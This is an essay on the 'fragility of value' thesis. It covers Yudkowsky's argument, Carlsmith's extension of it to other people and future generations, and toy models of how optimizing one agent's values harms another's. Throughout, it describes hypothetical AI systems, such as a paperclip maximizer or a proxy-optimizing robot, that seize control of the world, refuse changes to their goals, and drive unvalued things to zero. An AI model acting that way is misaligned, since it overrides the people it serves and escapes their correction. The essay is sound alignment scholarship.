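# Fragility of Value Between People and Across Generations

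## The fragility thesis and its original argument

The fragility thesis holds that human values have many parts, and that if a very powerful agent rebuilt the world according to values that were almost human but lacked any one of several of these parts, the future would be almost worthless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of artificial intelligence, proposed it in *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay for Overcoming Bias, the blog where he and the economist Robin Hanson then wrote. He had machines in mind, and AI researchers still rely on the idea. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, credit him with this use of "fragile" and describe the fragility of human value as an assumption behind a core argument that AI is dangerous.

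The thesis could also apply to people, though. People disagree about what matters, and every generation drops some values that its grandparents held dear. If a small error in a machine's values would ruin the future, would a stranger or our own great-grandchildren also ruin it if they were in charge?

Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shapes it. A goal system is whatever in an agent determines which outcomes it works towards. He does not define metamorals, but his later remarks suggest fairly clearly that they are the standards by which people judge and revise their morals. He presents this inheritance as necessary for a good future, but does not claim that it is sufficient. He does not argue the claim in full, since by his own estimate its defence draws on three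 quarters of what he had written for the blog, and the essay mostly assumes that the reader knows that material.

### The terms of the argument

Terminal values are things people want for their own sake, and instrumental values are things they want because they lead to something else. A bus ticket is an instrumental value for almost everyone, while friendship is at least partly a terminal value for most people. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

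Hard optimization means searching a very large space of possible outcomes for the one that scores highest on a given set of values. Cross and colleagues formalize this with a number k, the agent's optimizing power. At k = 0 the agent changes nothing. As k grows, probability concentrates on the states of the world that the agent scores highest. In one of their examples, the Boltzmann optimizer, each state x has a final probability proportional to p(x) × e^(k·g(x)), where p(x) is its probability before the agent acts and g(x) is the agent's score for it.

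Suppose there are only two states, equally likely at the start, and the agent scores them at 0.9 and 1.0. The higher-scoring state gets a probability of about 52% with k = 1, 73% with k = 10, and about 99.995% with k = 100. A weak optimizer therefore barely changes the probabilities, even when its scores contain mistakes. With a strong optimizer, the outcome depends almost entirely on which state scores highest, so a mistake about that can be very harmful.

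The standard example of a strong optimizer with a bad goal is the paperclip maximizer, which *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its only goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. It is much more intelligent than any human, so it finds ways to turn sand, water, air and finally people into paperclips, and it continues until the whole universe consists of them.

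### Three minds with one value missing

A paperclip maximizer shares none of our terminal values, so we would expect to find its universe worthless. *Value is Fragile* makes a more ambitious argument, using cases in which a mind has nearly all of our values.

The first mind has almost all of human value but lacks boredom, Yudkowsky's name for our desire not to do the same thing over and over. This mind works out the best experience available and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time.

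Yudkowsky's second example is a mind that knows exactly which feelings humans most enjoy but lacks the idea that those feelings should be about something real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover, or helped a friend, without having done any of these things. Yudkowsky says it has become its own "experience machine", the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a hypothetical device that gives people any experience they like. Nozick asked whether people would plug themselves into it.

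The third case is roughly the converse. An agent values everything that humans value except subjective experience, and the result is an optimizer without consciousness that makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky is not sure this is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

These cases are not equally convincing. The third, if it is possible at all, is the strongest, since few people can name anything good about a universe that no one experiences. The boredom case is easier to reject. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good would consider the best moment repeated forever a great success. One reader who commented on Yudkowsky's companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, came close to this view. He saw no reason not to turn ourselves into "orgasmium", matter arranged only for bliss, once we have met our duties to prevent suffering elsewhere. The judgment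 that a future is worthless is always made by someone in particular, which matters a good deal when the question is about other people rather than machines.

The damage also comes about in different ways. Without consciousness, the remaining goods lose their value, much as a product falls to zero when one factor does. The replayed experience would be worth having once, and the loss comes from hard optimization, which uses all the resources that could have gone to something new on repeats. A less capable mind with the same gap in its values would waste only a little time.

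Yudkowsky writes that more than one kind of loss would destroy all value by itself, but that not every loss would, a qualification readers often drop. He gives no full list of the indispensable values. He comes closest in *In Praise of Boredom*, where he calls the attempt a fool's errand but names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities he would put at the top. He says that if you lose just one of these, "you lose most of the expected value of the Future", which is a weaker claim than losing all of it. Conversely, he writes that if an alien species had independently evolved just these few things, we might want to be friends with it.

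### Why another mind would not have these values by default

Yudkowsky rejects the objection that a superintelligence would see how stupid it is to repeat one experience forever and correct itself. He argues that an agent would judge any change to its utility function by the utility function it already has. A paperclip maximizer would therefore reject a change away from paperclips, because it would lead to fewer paperclips. The LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* adds that a paperclip maximizer does not disagree with us about morality. It could know which actions humans call right without being motivated by that knowledge, just as knowing which action yields the most paperclips does not motivate us.

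Another reply grants this for odd goals like paperclips but treats boredom as a special case. Any successful agent must sometimes try new things, so evolution or plain intelligence should produce boredom in all such agents. *In Praise of Boredom* addresses this reply. Yudkowsky says evolution may well have given our ancestors a taste for novelty because exploring was useful, but they came to value novelty as an end in itself, just as people enjoy sex when they use birth control. An agent that values exploration only for its results would behave differently. He imagines a paperclip maximizer that at first puts a lot of its resources into looking for better ways to harvest stars and make clips. As the good ideas run out and the search yields less, the agent gradually shifts its resources to making clips, and from then on it repeats the best method it knows. It never gets bored, because nothing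 in its utility function rewards a change.

When Yudkowsky's paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* came out in 2011, a reader on the forum LessWrong called this sequence implausible. The reader argued that expanding through a galaxy is an enormous problem that needs experiments on a huge scale, so even purely instrumental curiosity would last a very long time. That seems a fair point about timing, and it would make the interesting period longer than Yudkowsky suggests. But it does not give the agent a reason to keep exploring once exploration stops being useful, and a thesis about the whole future depends mostly on what happens after that.

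He makes a similar case for sympathy. According to a summary in the *Rationality Reading Group*, most possible agents would model the minds around them as they model any other complex system, without feeling what those minds feel. Humans do feel what others feel, partly because we came to model each other by putting ourselves in the other's place.

### Complexity and fragility

Complexity of value and fragility of value are separate claims that are often made together. Complexity means that human values take a long description and cannot be reduced to a few simple rules. Fragility means that small errors in the description cause large losses of value. The LessWrong wiki explains fragility with a telephone number, which is short but fragile, since dialing nine of the ten digits correctly does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. A digital photograph takes a long description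 but still shows the same face after losing a few pixels. Showing that human values are complex is therefore not enough to establish that they are fragile.

Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value*, an entry last edited in 2016, distinguishes the complexity of value from its fragility. To argue for complexity, he uses the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. It includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation, and the items do not obviously reduce to one another. Freedom, for example, does not seem to matter to us only because it makes us happy. A machine whose only goal was happiness might grant some freedom if it had little power to change things, but with a lot of power it would find a more direct route, such as creating a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

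He also imagines a programmer trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first offers a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction it offers a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction, a human in a convincing simulation. Then the programmer has to explain that relationships should be with real people, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer leaves out something the programmer wants but had not thought to say.

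Yudkowsky doubts that human values rest on a simple principle that nobody has found yet. His reason is that there are far fewer short descriptions than long ones, so most long strings have no short description. He grants that this does not prove that every attempt to simplify human value must fail. Human values come from a particular evolutionary history and are not a random string, so this counting argument can only set a starting presumption.

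He illustrates fragility with invented numbers. If a definition of worthwhile happiness takes exactly 1,000 bytes, an AI that has only 950 of them may produce 0% of the possible value, rather than the 95% one might expect. The example behind the numbers is again the missing conscious observer. Fragility therefore has weaker support than complexity. It rests on a few striking cases and on the reasons for thinking that hard optimization will exploit whatever the definition left out.

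The claim that human values are complex is also easy to confuse with the claim that they would lead to a complex future. Wei Dai (2010), in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, accepts that our preferences do not reduce to a few rules but objects to conflating the two claims. An agent with a very long list of values could still choose a rather simple universe.

### What inheritance allows

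In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky expects readers to find the thesis narrow-minded and to ask why the future should suit the prejudices of one species of primate. He answers that he has no objection to a galactic civilization of strange beings who pursue pleasures he could not empathize with and form alliances for incomprehensible purposes. In his view, that is the future we get if things go right. But he denies that such a civilization would appear by itself after the chain of inheritance had broken. The wish for a varied and surprising universe is also a human value, and only some humans have it. Such a universe will come about only if an agent with that wish acts on it.

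Yudkowsky argues that when people abandon an old moral rule, they do so by appealing to a higher one, or metamoral. Someone who used to think that only his own tribe deserved fair treatment, and who later extends it to outsiders, may be applying a standard of consistency that he held all along. Such change can go very far, but change for the better needs some criterion of improvement, which Yudkowsky locates in "our brains, and our brains alone". On the most natural reading, then, our descendants may have morals quite unlike ours, provided they reached them by human standards for changing morals.

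His other 2011 paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, a much shorter version of the longer one, fits this reading. In it he recommends that an AI learn and inherit human values in detail as a starting point for further reflection. His 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, was to act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected further, where those wishes agree.

The essay sets no threshold for how much inheritance is enough, though "detailed" and "reliable" are matters of degree. All three of its cases remove a value completely. Strangers hardly ever lack boredom or consciousness altogether. They weigh novelty against comfort differently, or loyalty against fairness, and the essay leaves open whether a changed weight does as much harm as a missing value. Later versions of the claim are broader. Yudkowsky's entry covers mutating the definition, and Cross and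 colleagues describe modifying an accurate description of human values and then optimizing the world for the result. If only omissions count, most people's values would probably be close enough, but if any modification can be fatal, perhaps only one's own are. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's general version, value fragility, leans toward the second reading.

The essay is just as vague about which humans the inheritance should come from. Yudkowsky writes of "human morals" as if they were all the same, which does little harm when the alternative is paperclips. Yet people already seem to differ about boredom. In the first comment under *In Praise of Boredom*, a reader who is apparently Hanson asks whether the essay describes the human concept of boredom or only Yudkowsky's, since plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year for money and status. Another reader contrasts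 people who can play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times with people who must have each new Final Fantasy, and wonders how the two groups should divide the universe's resources. Readers' remarks hardly count as data, but Yudkowsky himself says in the essay that aliens who were satisfied by pixels of a slightly different shade would have a civilization that was very boring from our perspective. If a difference in the strictness of boredom can make one species' civilization boring to another, showing that it can't have the same effect between two people would take further argument.

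His short list supports the other side. If sympathy, boredom and consciousness might be enough for friendship with aliens, almost every human stranger qualifies easily. But being worth befriending is a lower standard than being fit to shape the entire future, and he does not say how much lower.

For descendants, the difficult word in the thesis is "reliable". Children get their values through genes and upbringing, and nobody designed either to pass on metamorals intact. Hanson's later objection about value drift starts from roughly this point. A great-grandchild could keep our sympathy and taste for novelty but lose our way of telling an improvement from a mere change. Read literally, the thesis would also count this as a failure of reliable inheritance, although Yudkowsky's essay describes no such case.

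## The argument extended from machines to other people

Under Yudkowsky's thesis, human morals are necessary for a good future, but any given human's morals may not be enough. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) asks how many humans would fail the test that Yudkowsky set for machines. He knows the question annoys people who expect AI to kill everyone and see little point in arguing about which humans should be in charge, and he agrees that such disputes should sometimes be dropped. But he thinks the human case is worth studying because people have a long history of living with each other's values and no such history with artificial minds. Seven months later, in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) separated the claims that he had conflated in the first essay.

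### The premises

Both essays rely on the notion of values on reflection, the values a person would hold after an idealized process of learning, reasoning and resolving inner conflicts. The argument has three premises:

1. Non-convergence: if two people's psychologies differ slightly, for example in their desires or moral convictions, their values on reflection will also differ at least somewhat.
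2. Value fragility: if two agents have slightly different values on reflection, a future optimized very hard for one of them will by default be quite poor by the other's values.
3. Hard optimization in practice: sophisticated agents with mature technology will in fact optimize that hard.

Any two people's values differ at least slightly, so non-convergence and value fragility together imply that another person's ideal future is nearly worthless to you. Carlsmith's phrase is "quite low in value", which is slightly weaker. If the premise about hard optimization is also true, whoever gains control will bring about something close to their own ideal, and you will get very little out of it.

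Carlsmith admits that "on reflection" is ambiguous and has fairly serious problems, so he also offers a version of value fragility that covers any two value systems, whether or not anyone would endorse them after reflection. If a machine fills the universe with paperclips, the outcome is no better for us even if the machine would have preferred staples on reflection.

Non-convergence and value fragility can each be true without the other. Suppose that everyone alive today would settle on the same values after enough thought, but that hard optimization for even a slightly different set would leave nothing they cared about. We would then have good reason to fear a machine with almost-human values, but no reason to fear what other people would want after reflection. Now suppose that two people, Anna and Ben, think for a thousand years and still disagree. Anna's ideal is a galaxy of free and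 happy civilizations where music is the highest art, and Ben's is the same galaxy with poetry as the highest art. Each would still call the other's ideal future wonderful, so in their case non-convergence is true and value fragility is false.

Value fragility can also hold in only one direction. Carlsmith compares an agent that wants at least one paperclip with an agent that wants as many as possible. The maximizer's universe would fully satisfy the first agent, but the first agent's universe would be worth almost nothing to the maximizer. He adds that value fragility easily fails when one agent is "nice", meaning that it cares intrinsically about how well things go by the other's values.

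### Why small differences might become large

Extremal Goodhart is the closest thing to a formal argument for value fragility that Carlsmith has found. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. The extremal version concerns two measures that agree on ordinary cases but disagree on extreme ones.

Suppose that, among the outcomes people can bring about today, those that score high on my values also tend to score high on yours. A hard optimizer searches a far larger space, where most outcomes are unlike anything either of us has considered. If the correlation doesn't hold there, you can expect the best outcome by my values to be about as good by yours as one picked at random, and most people would see almost nothing of value in a random arrangement of matter.

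This is a much stronger claim than the familiar observation that the extremes of two correlated measures rarely coincide. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) explains that observation. For example, the tennis players with the fastest recorded serves are very good, but they are not the best players of their time. Lewis supposes that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent of each other. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, about 500 will be three above. The ten will probably be close to average in conscientiousness. About eleven of the 500 should be at least two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and those eleven will be richer than a typical member of the ten. So the richest person is probably not the most intelligent.

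But the ten still do very well, with average wealth in this model nearly three standard deviations above the population's. More generally, if both measures follow a normal distribution, the expected score on one is the score on the other multiplied by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, someone four standard deviations above average on the first measure should be about two above on the second. (Lewis gives this figure for an R-squared of 0.5, but it is correct for a correlation coefficient of 0.5.) If my values and yours were related this way, optimizing harder for mine would keep improving the future by yours too, but more slowly. Value fragility therefore requires the correlation to collapse at the extremes, not just to be imperfect. Carlsmith accepts that much more needs to be said about when and why it would collapse.

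In *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) gives a reason to suspect that morality is the worse case. He starts from surveys of happiness. When researchers ask people to rate their lives between the worst and the best possible, Scandinavian countries come out happiest. Latin American countries lead when researchers ask about positive emotions, and African countries lead when they ask about meaning. Yet everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Alexander suggests that we learn what happiness is from clear cases like these, which fit several definitions equally well. Two people could therefore agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never notice that they have different concepts of it.

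Alexander thinks we learn morality in much the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who base morality on rules all agree that it is bad to steal from the poor and good to give to charity. He then takes each view to its extreme, with deliberately silly results. The utilitarian fills the universe with rats on heroin, the believer spends all his time singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and the rule-follower becomes a libertarian.

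At this point Alexander doubts his own metaphor. People with a very strong grip still have fairly strong arms, but a believer would find a universe of drugged rats abominable rather than second-best. He prefers to compare morality to the Bay Area's train map. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland all the lines share one route, so it doesn't matter which train you take. After that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

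The train map fits extremal Goodhart much better than Lewis's ellipses do. Still, Alexander's examples are weaker evidence about people than about moral theories, because they compare theories, and few people's values are as simple as a theory. He says he intuitively tries to follow all the lines at once, so every terminus repels him. Someone who optimized for everything they care about would presumably avoid both the rats and the cubes. But nobody knows what such a mixture of intuitions implies once the lines separate, and two people with the same mixture could well resolve it differently.

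### Whether people would still differ after reflection

People might nevertheless come to hold the same values if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He shows why it needs a defence by taking arguments that machines will end up with alien goals and asking which parts do not apply to us.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, expects the first artificial minds to be piles of messy, interconnected parts with no clearly separate goal. He thinks what they end up pursuing will depend on the details of how they resolve their inner tensions. Carlsmith points out that this is also a fair description of human minds.

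Yudkowsky's argument is about the difference between beliefs and goals. Failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing comparable corrects a utility function, and many different utility functions are internally consistent. An agent that reflects on its values could therefore end up with any of many different sets, depending on which it started with. If that is true of machines, it seems to be true of people too.

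People start out more similar to one another than to a machine. They share genes, bodies, basic brain structure and much of their upbringing, and a machine shares few of these. Carlsmith grants this but says nobody has yet shown that it is enough to exempt people from the argument. Extremal Goodhart, as he states it, sets no minimum for how different two sets of values must be before it applies.

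### Disagreements between humans

Some people already want futures that Yudkowsky considers ruined. Several of Carlsmith's friends accept experience machines or repeating the best moment forever. If they would still accept these futures on reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard they are paperclip maximizers relative to him. Carlsmith also knows a few people who tie moral importance less closely to consciousness than Yudkowsky does, though Carlsmith calls this a fringe view.

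The friends' ideal future may still have value even though they disagree with Yudkowsky about what is best. Carlsmith dislikes experience machines but thinks a universe full of bliss would be worth giving up a lot for if the alternative were paperclips. Anyone who shares that reaction would see the friends' future as a large loss of value, but one well short of the total loss in Yudkowsky's thesis.

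Classical and negative utilitarians differ more sharply. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, after subtracting suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Carlsmith observes that the two groups think in similar ways and even write for similar blogs. Yet if each could optimize without limit, classical utilitarians would seek a universe of bliss and negative utilitarians would seek nothingness.

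The conflict is lopsided, though, because an empty universe contains nothing a classical utilitarian wants, but Carlsmith notes in his later essay that people who focus on suffering are fairly content with a world of paperclips or rocks, since nothing in it suffers. By the same reasoning, they should have little objection to a universe of pure bliss, as long as nobody suffers in it or on the way to it. Value fragility then holds for the classical utilitarian but not for the negative utilitarian. The estimate that extreme outcomes are as good as random ones has the same exception, since a random universe is bad only for people who want something that random universes lack.

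The case of two hedonists, which Carlsmith credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, involves the smallest difference. In it, classical utilitarians reflect and split into many factions with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. One faction wants to turn all matter into hedonium-1, its preferred arrangement for producing pleasure, and another wants hedonium-2. Carlsmith asks whether they would be paperclip maximizers to each other.

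The answer depends on how quickly value falls as the recipe changes. If the second faction thinks hedonium-1 is 99% as pleasant as its own version, it loses only 1% of the value. It loses everything only if it thinks hedonium-1 lacks something essential to pleasure. The example therefore illustrates what value fragility would mean between near-identical people, but it gives no evidence that value falls that fast. Carlsmith also mentions that human reflection might steer away from conclusions that depend on such accidents, and he again calls this a convenient hypothesis.

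Egoists' values conflict even without strange technology. Bob and Sally each want pleasure and status for themselves. Their values differ only in who benefits, but Bob's ideal future has no place for Sally unless she is useful or pleasant to him. Most people are less selfish but still favour their family and community over strangers, and Carlsmith thinks this milder partiality can produce the same problem.

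People's partial desires, meaning those for themselves and the people they love, might saturate once they have enough. A person with access to a galaxy could give everyone they love a superb life using a tiny fraction of it, and might then use the rest according to more impartial values. Saturation is plausible for the desire to live comfortably, but less so for the desire for status, which depends on having more than others. Carlsmith also asks whether, if saturation makes people safer than machines, we could build machines whose desires saturate too.

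### Whether anyone would optimize that hard

Carlsmith reads Yudkowsky as assuming that, unless civilization collapses or people coordinate very actively, some agent will become vastly more capable and push the whole reachable universe in its preferred direction. This assumption also applies to humans, since people with superintelligent help could do the same.

The amount of optimization matters more when comparing people's values with each other than when comparing them with the goal of making paperclips. Carlsmith observes that even a mild effort to make paperclips produces little that humans value, because the two goals have so little in common. Similar values need stronger optimization before they lead to different outcomes. Total utilitarians want the largest sum of welfare and average utilitarians want the highest average, but with ordinary amounts of power both would probably spend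 the day helping people who are badly off. Carlsmith says it is an open question how much optimization it takes for such similar values to diverge.

A reader of *An even deeper atheism* objected that if we should fear powerful agents who don't share our exact values, we should also consider population growth bad for us, since each new person dilutes our influence. He doubts that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion, so he concludes that the argument needs revising. But population growth does not give any newcomer the power to remake the world. Newcomers live in ordinary conditions, where people with different values still want mostly the same things, and they grow food and invent things that the rest of us want. The objection therefore does not refute non-convergence or value fragility, but it is a good reason not to apply their conclusion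 to everyday life.

Carlsmith gives several reasons to doubt that even very capable agents would optimize to the extreme. He considers it a substantive hypothesis that nearly all of them would come to maximize a utility function. They might care about how they act as well as the results, as people do when they keep a promise that has become inconvenient. An agent might also get 99% of what it wants from few resources and have only a weak interest in the remaining galaxies.

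He also notes that a less optimized future seems to be just a worse one, which is a difficulty for anyone who hopes for gentler optimization. Uncertainty about one's own values provides a partial answer. Under the LessWrong copy of *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, one commenter suggests taking all the moral views that fit ordinary cases and scaling them so that they roughly agree there. The agent would then score each action by the lowest expected value it has under any of these views, and choose the action with the highest score. The commenter says this guarantees a result no worse than ordinary life. Even an extremely powerful agent that followed this rule would refuse both the rats and the cubes. Another commenter would rather keep the world away from such choices altogether, because no morality works in every possible world.

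### The regress to the present self

Carlsmith uses "deep atheism" to mean a basic mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence, which he finds in Yudkowsky's writing. Yudkowsky still trusts human hearts, however. The deeper atheism of the essay's title comes from applying value fragility to those hearts too, however small the differences between people's values.

The argument implies that nobody else should control the future, because nobody else's values are exactly the same as mine. My later self fails this test too. Carlsmith imagines that I read a book, watch a documentary, fall in love or get indigestion, and that this changes my values very slightly for no good reason. I can then trust only my present self with the universe, and I will no longer be that self by the time I have made a plan to put it in charge.

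Taken strictly, the argument leaves nobody to trust, not even my present self. If Alexander is right, my current values are intuitions that conflict in unfamiliar situations, and Carlsmith notes that it may be unclear what it means to optimize contradictory values. I would have to sort them out first, and doing that would change them.

Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would do far better than paperclips, because they wouldn't kill everyone and would make the future a nice place to live. In the later essay, he tries to imagine the ideal futures of various people and says he would not be surprised to find them "pretty great" by his own reflective values. His best guess is also that non-convergence is false as a general rule, since small variations on a single person would often end up with the same values. He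 offers these as impressions and says the terms are too vague for a clean test.

He claims only that the ideas behind Yudkowsky's view of AI tend to lead towards counting more and more agents as paperclip maximizers. Anyone who wants to stop before reaching the present self has to modify one of those ideas or add a fact about human beings that softens it. He does not think this is necessarily difficult. He prefers to worry less about whose values are exactly right and more about the balance of power, since people have never shared a utility function and have mostly got by without giving anyone complete control.

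### Does the regress refute the fragility thesis?

Someone could consistently accept the regress's conclusion that only their present self is fit to rule, but its last steps are hard to believe. Few people would expect a worthless universe if the person they will be next week gained control of everything and optimized as hard as possible. If they are right, then either that future self would reach the same values on reflection, or a slight difference in values does not ruin the result. The example already assumes hard optimization, so at least one of the other two premises must fail for very small differences.

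The regress refutes only the claim that any difference in values, however small, is fatal. Yudkowsky's original thesis can survive this, since his cases all remove a whole value. A universe without consciousness looks no better once we learn that next week's self can be trusted. He comes closer to the refuted claim when he writes that value falls off rapidly as one mutates an exact definition of worthwhile happiness, but even if it does, a small enough change can still lose little.

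Once the repair allows that some differences are harmless, a defender of the thesis has to say which ones, and an almost-human machine's differences may turn out to be among them. Carlsmith suggests that if extremal Goodhart does little damage between humans, this could be evidence about how much it does with different kinds of AI. The repair also doesn't settle the matter for strangers, who differ from me much more than my self next week does. And even if each of a thousand successors is acceptable to the one before, small losses can add up, so the last may still have values that the first would find appalling.

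Finding the limit means testing the premises separately. The next section uses small mathematical models to test value fragility. The following sections cover surveys, which measure how much people differ to begin with, and the debate about idealized values, which tests non-convergence directly. The sections on generational change and on Hanson's objection test non-convergence again, with our descendants in place of our contemporaries. The section on divided power examines hard optimization by considering what happens when no single agent can remake everything.

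## When pursuing one person's values hard leaves little for another

Katja Grace, who studies the risks of advanced AI, agrees that it is hard to describe the future we want, but she doubts that a description with slightly wrong values would lead to a worthless future. The usual examples leave out a whole value, such as consciousness, which she compares to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A system that learns about faces from many examples also learns them imperfectly, but what it learns is usually still very facelike. People learn their values largely from examples too, so if her point is right about machines, it should apply at least as well to strangers and grandchildren.

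Grace also thinks the examples assume an agent that takes over the world suddenly and keeps its values forever. The world is already full of agents whose values don't match humanity's. Most individuals' values differ slightly and a few differ greatly, but laws, social pressure and individual crusades keep things from going badly wrong. If a new agent gains influence slowly, the outcome depends on whether others can correct it faster than its power grows. Someone who replied to her pointed out that these restraints work because even the strongest governments can't control most of the world. They might fail against an actor more powerful than most others combined.

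### What it means for value to be fragile

Alex Turner, another AI researcher, thought that Grace and the people who replied to her were often debating different claims. He defines fragility as how much worse the future gets, by human standards, when a powerful agent's motives are changed in a given situation. This depends on how the motives change and how the agent steers the future. A maximizer always takes the option it scores highest, while a "quantilizer" picks at random from, say, the best 1% of its options. The same flawed values could be disastrous in a maximizer and fairly harmless in a quantilizer. So two people can agree completely about human values and still disagree about whether value is fragile, because one imagines a sudden takeover and the other a slow process with many corrections.

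Turner also noticed a gap in Yudkowsky's argument. If nobody steers the future by human values, the future won't be optimized for them, but that doesn't mean it will contain almost nothing of worth. Turner fills the gap by arguing that even a merely decent future uses a lot of resources, and most purposes have other uses for the same matter and energy. This is convincing when the competing goal is making paperclips, but less so when it is satisfying another person's values, since someone who loves music and someone who loves poetry would both devote a lot of resources to keeping people alive and happy.

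John Wentworth, who also works on AI alignment, preferred to leave the steering aside and ask what "slightly different" means. Two sets of values can be close by one measure of distance and far apart by another. Let u be the utility function we care about and u′ a slightly different one. Wentworth asked for which distances between u and u′ the best achievable outcome under u′ must also be nearly the best achievable under u. Turner agreed that this was basically what he had in mind.

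Pursuing one person's values hard does little harm to another's if the two people score every outcome similarly. Suppose Anna and Ben, who disagreed about music and poetry, each score every possible outcome from 0 to 1, and their scores never differ by more than ε. Then Anna's favourite outcome is at most 2ε worse for Ben than his own favourite. Anna scores her favourite at least as high as she scores Ben's, and she scores Ben's favourite at most ε lower than he does. Ben scores Anna's favourite at most ε lower than she does, so he loses at most 2ε in total. If ε is 0.05, he loses no more than a tenth of the scale, however hard Anna optimizes.

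This bound, which Turner mentions in a slightly different form, implies that value is fragile only if Anna and Ben score at least one outcome very differently and Anna's search finds it. This can happen even if they agree about every outcome they have ever encountered.

Wentworth also sketched a toy model of what happens near the best outcome. Close to its peak, a smooth function looks like an upside-down bowl, which may be steep in some directions and almost flat in others. If Anna's choice lies a distance dᵢ away from Ben's best outcome in direction i, Ben's loss is roughly

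½(λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …),

where each λ says how steeply the bowl curves in that direction. (Mathematicians call the λs the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, up to a change of sign.) Suppose λ is 0.02 for the style of the buildings and 2 for how free people are. A step of 0.5 then costs Ben 0.0025 if it changes only the buildings but 0.25 if it changes only freedom. If the available outcomes differ only in directions that Ben hardly cares about, Anna can't hurt him much.

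The model also implies that halving the distance cuts the loss to a quarter, so very small differences cause almost no loss. That fits the intuition that I could safely leave the universe to the person I will be next week. But Wentworth warned that the model has a very long list of problems. It covers only outcomes near Ben's best one, and optimizing hard for different values may lead far from it.

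### Two people and two goods

Anna and Ben have one unit of resources to divide between music and poetry, with a share x going to music. Anna gives music a weight of 0.6 and poetry 0.4, and Ben does the reverse. If Anna chooses x, how much value Ben keeps depends on how the two goods combine.

Suppose value is a weighted sum, so that Anna wants to maximize 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x), where x is the share of resources that goes to music and the rest goes to poetry. Each unit of resources is worth more to her as music, so she sets x = 1 and poetry gets nothing. This outcome is worth 0.4 to Ben, which is 67% of the 0.6 he could have had.

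Now suppose each good has diminishing returns, so that its value grows with the square root of its share. Anna maximizes 0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x), and her best division gives music 69%. Ben scores that division at 0.666, which is 92% of his maximum of 0.721. The squares of √x and √(1 − x) add up to 1, so every division is a point on a circle of radius 1, and each person's best point lies in the direction of their own weights. The fraction of his maximum that Ben gets is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, 0.48/0.52.

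Finally, suppose value is a weighted product, which for Anna is x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4, where x is the share given to music. She gives music 60%, while Ben would have given it 40%. Under her choice, Ben again gets 92% of the value he would have had from his own.

If Anna doesn't care about poetry at all, she spends everything on music in all three cases. The table shows how much value Ben still gets, as a share of the most he could get.

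| How the goods combine | Anna's weights are 0.6 and 0.4 | Anna ignores poetry |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 67% | 67% |
| Weighted sum of square roots | 92% | 55% |
| Weighted product | 92% | 0% |

Only one of the six numbers represents a nearly worthless outcome. In that case, a value is left out and the goods are useless without each other, as in Yudkowsky's example of a future without consciousness.

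With a weighted sum, two people's ideal futures can have nothing in common even though each person would lose little if the other's came about. Suppose Anna gives music a weight of 0.51 and poetry 0.49, and Ben does the reverse. Anna would still fill the world with music and Ben would still fill it with poetry, but Anna's world would give Ben 96% of the value he would get from his own.

Anna can leave Ben with little even if she omits nothing he values, but only if their weights are very different. If Anna's weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and Ben's are the reverse, he keeps 11% with the sum, 22% with square roots and 17% with the product. No sharp line separates a small weight from an omission. With Ben's original weights and value as a product, he keeps 47% if Anna gives poetry a weight of 10%, 12% if she gives it 1%, and 3% if she gives it 0.1%.

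### One pattern copied everywhere

Diminishing returns protect Ben because they make Anna want some of both goods. They don't help him if each unit of resources counts separately and one use of it beats all the others. Anna then copies her favourite pattern everywhere, which might be a kind of mind or a moment of bliss. Ben gets a share of his best possible future equal to his rating of her pattern divided by his rating of his own favourite, both per unit of resources. This share doesn't depend on the size of the universe. The two factions that want different kinds of hedonium are in this position.

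Copying also makes the outcome riskier for Ben. If Anna filled the universe with a thousand different patterns and Ben saw value in half of them, he would probably be fairly content. If she filled it with copies of a single pattern, he could be left with nothing he values. Anna's preference for variety would therefore protect Ben too, even if he doesn't share it.

### What happens to omitted values

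In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about objectives that leave out some of what a person values. They describe the world by a list of attributes. The person wants more of each, but limited resources mean that nobody can raise all of them forever. A robot optimizes a "proxy", an objective that includes only some of the attributes. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level, because as long as a missing attribute is above its minimum, the robot can take resources from it and use them to increase an attribute in the proxy.

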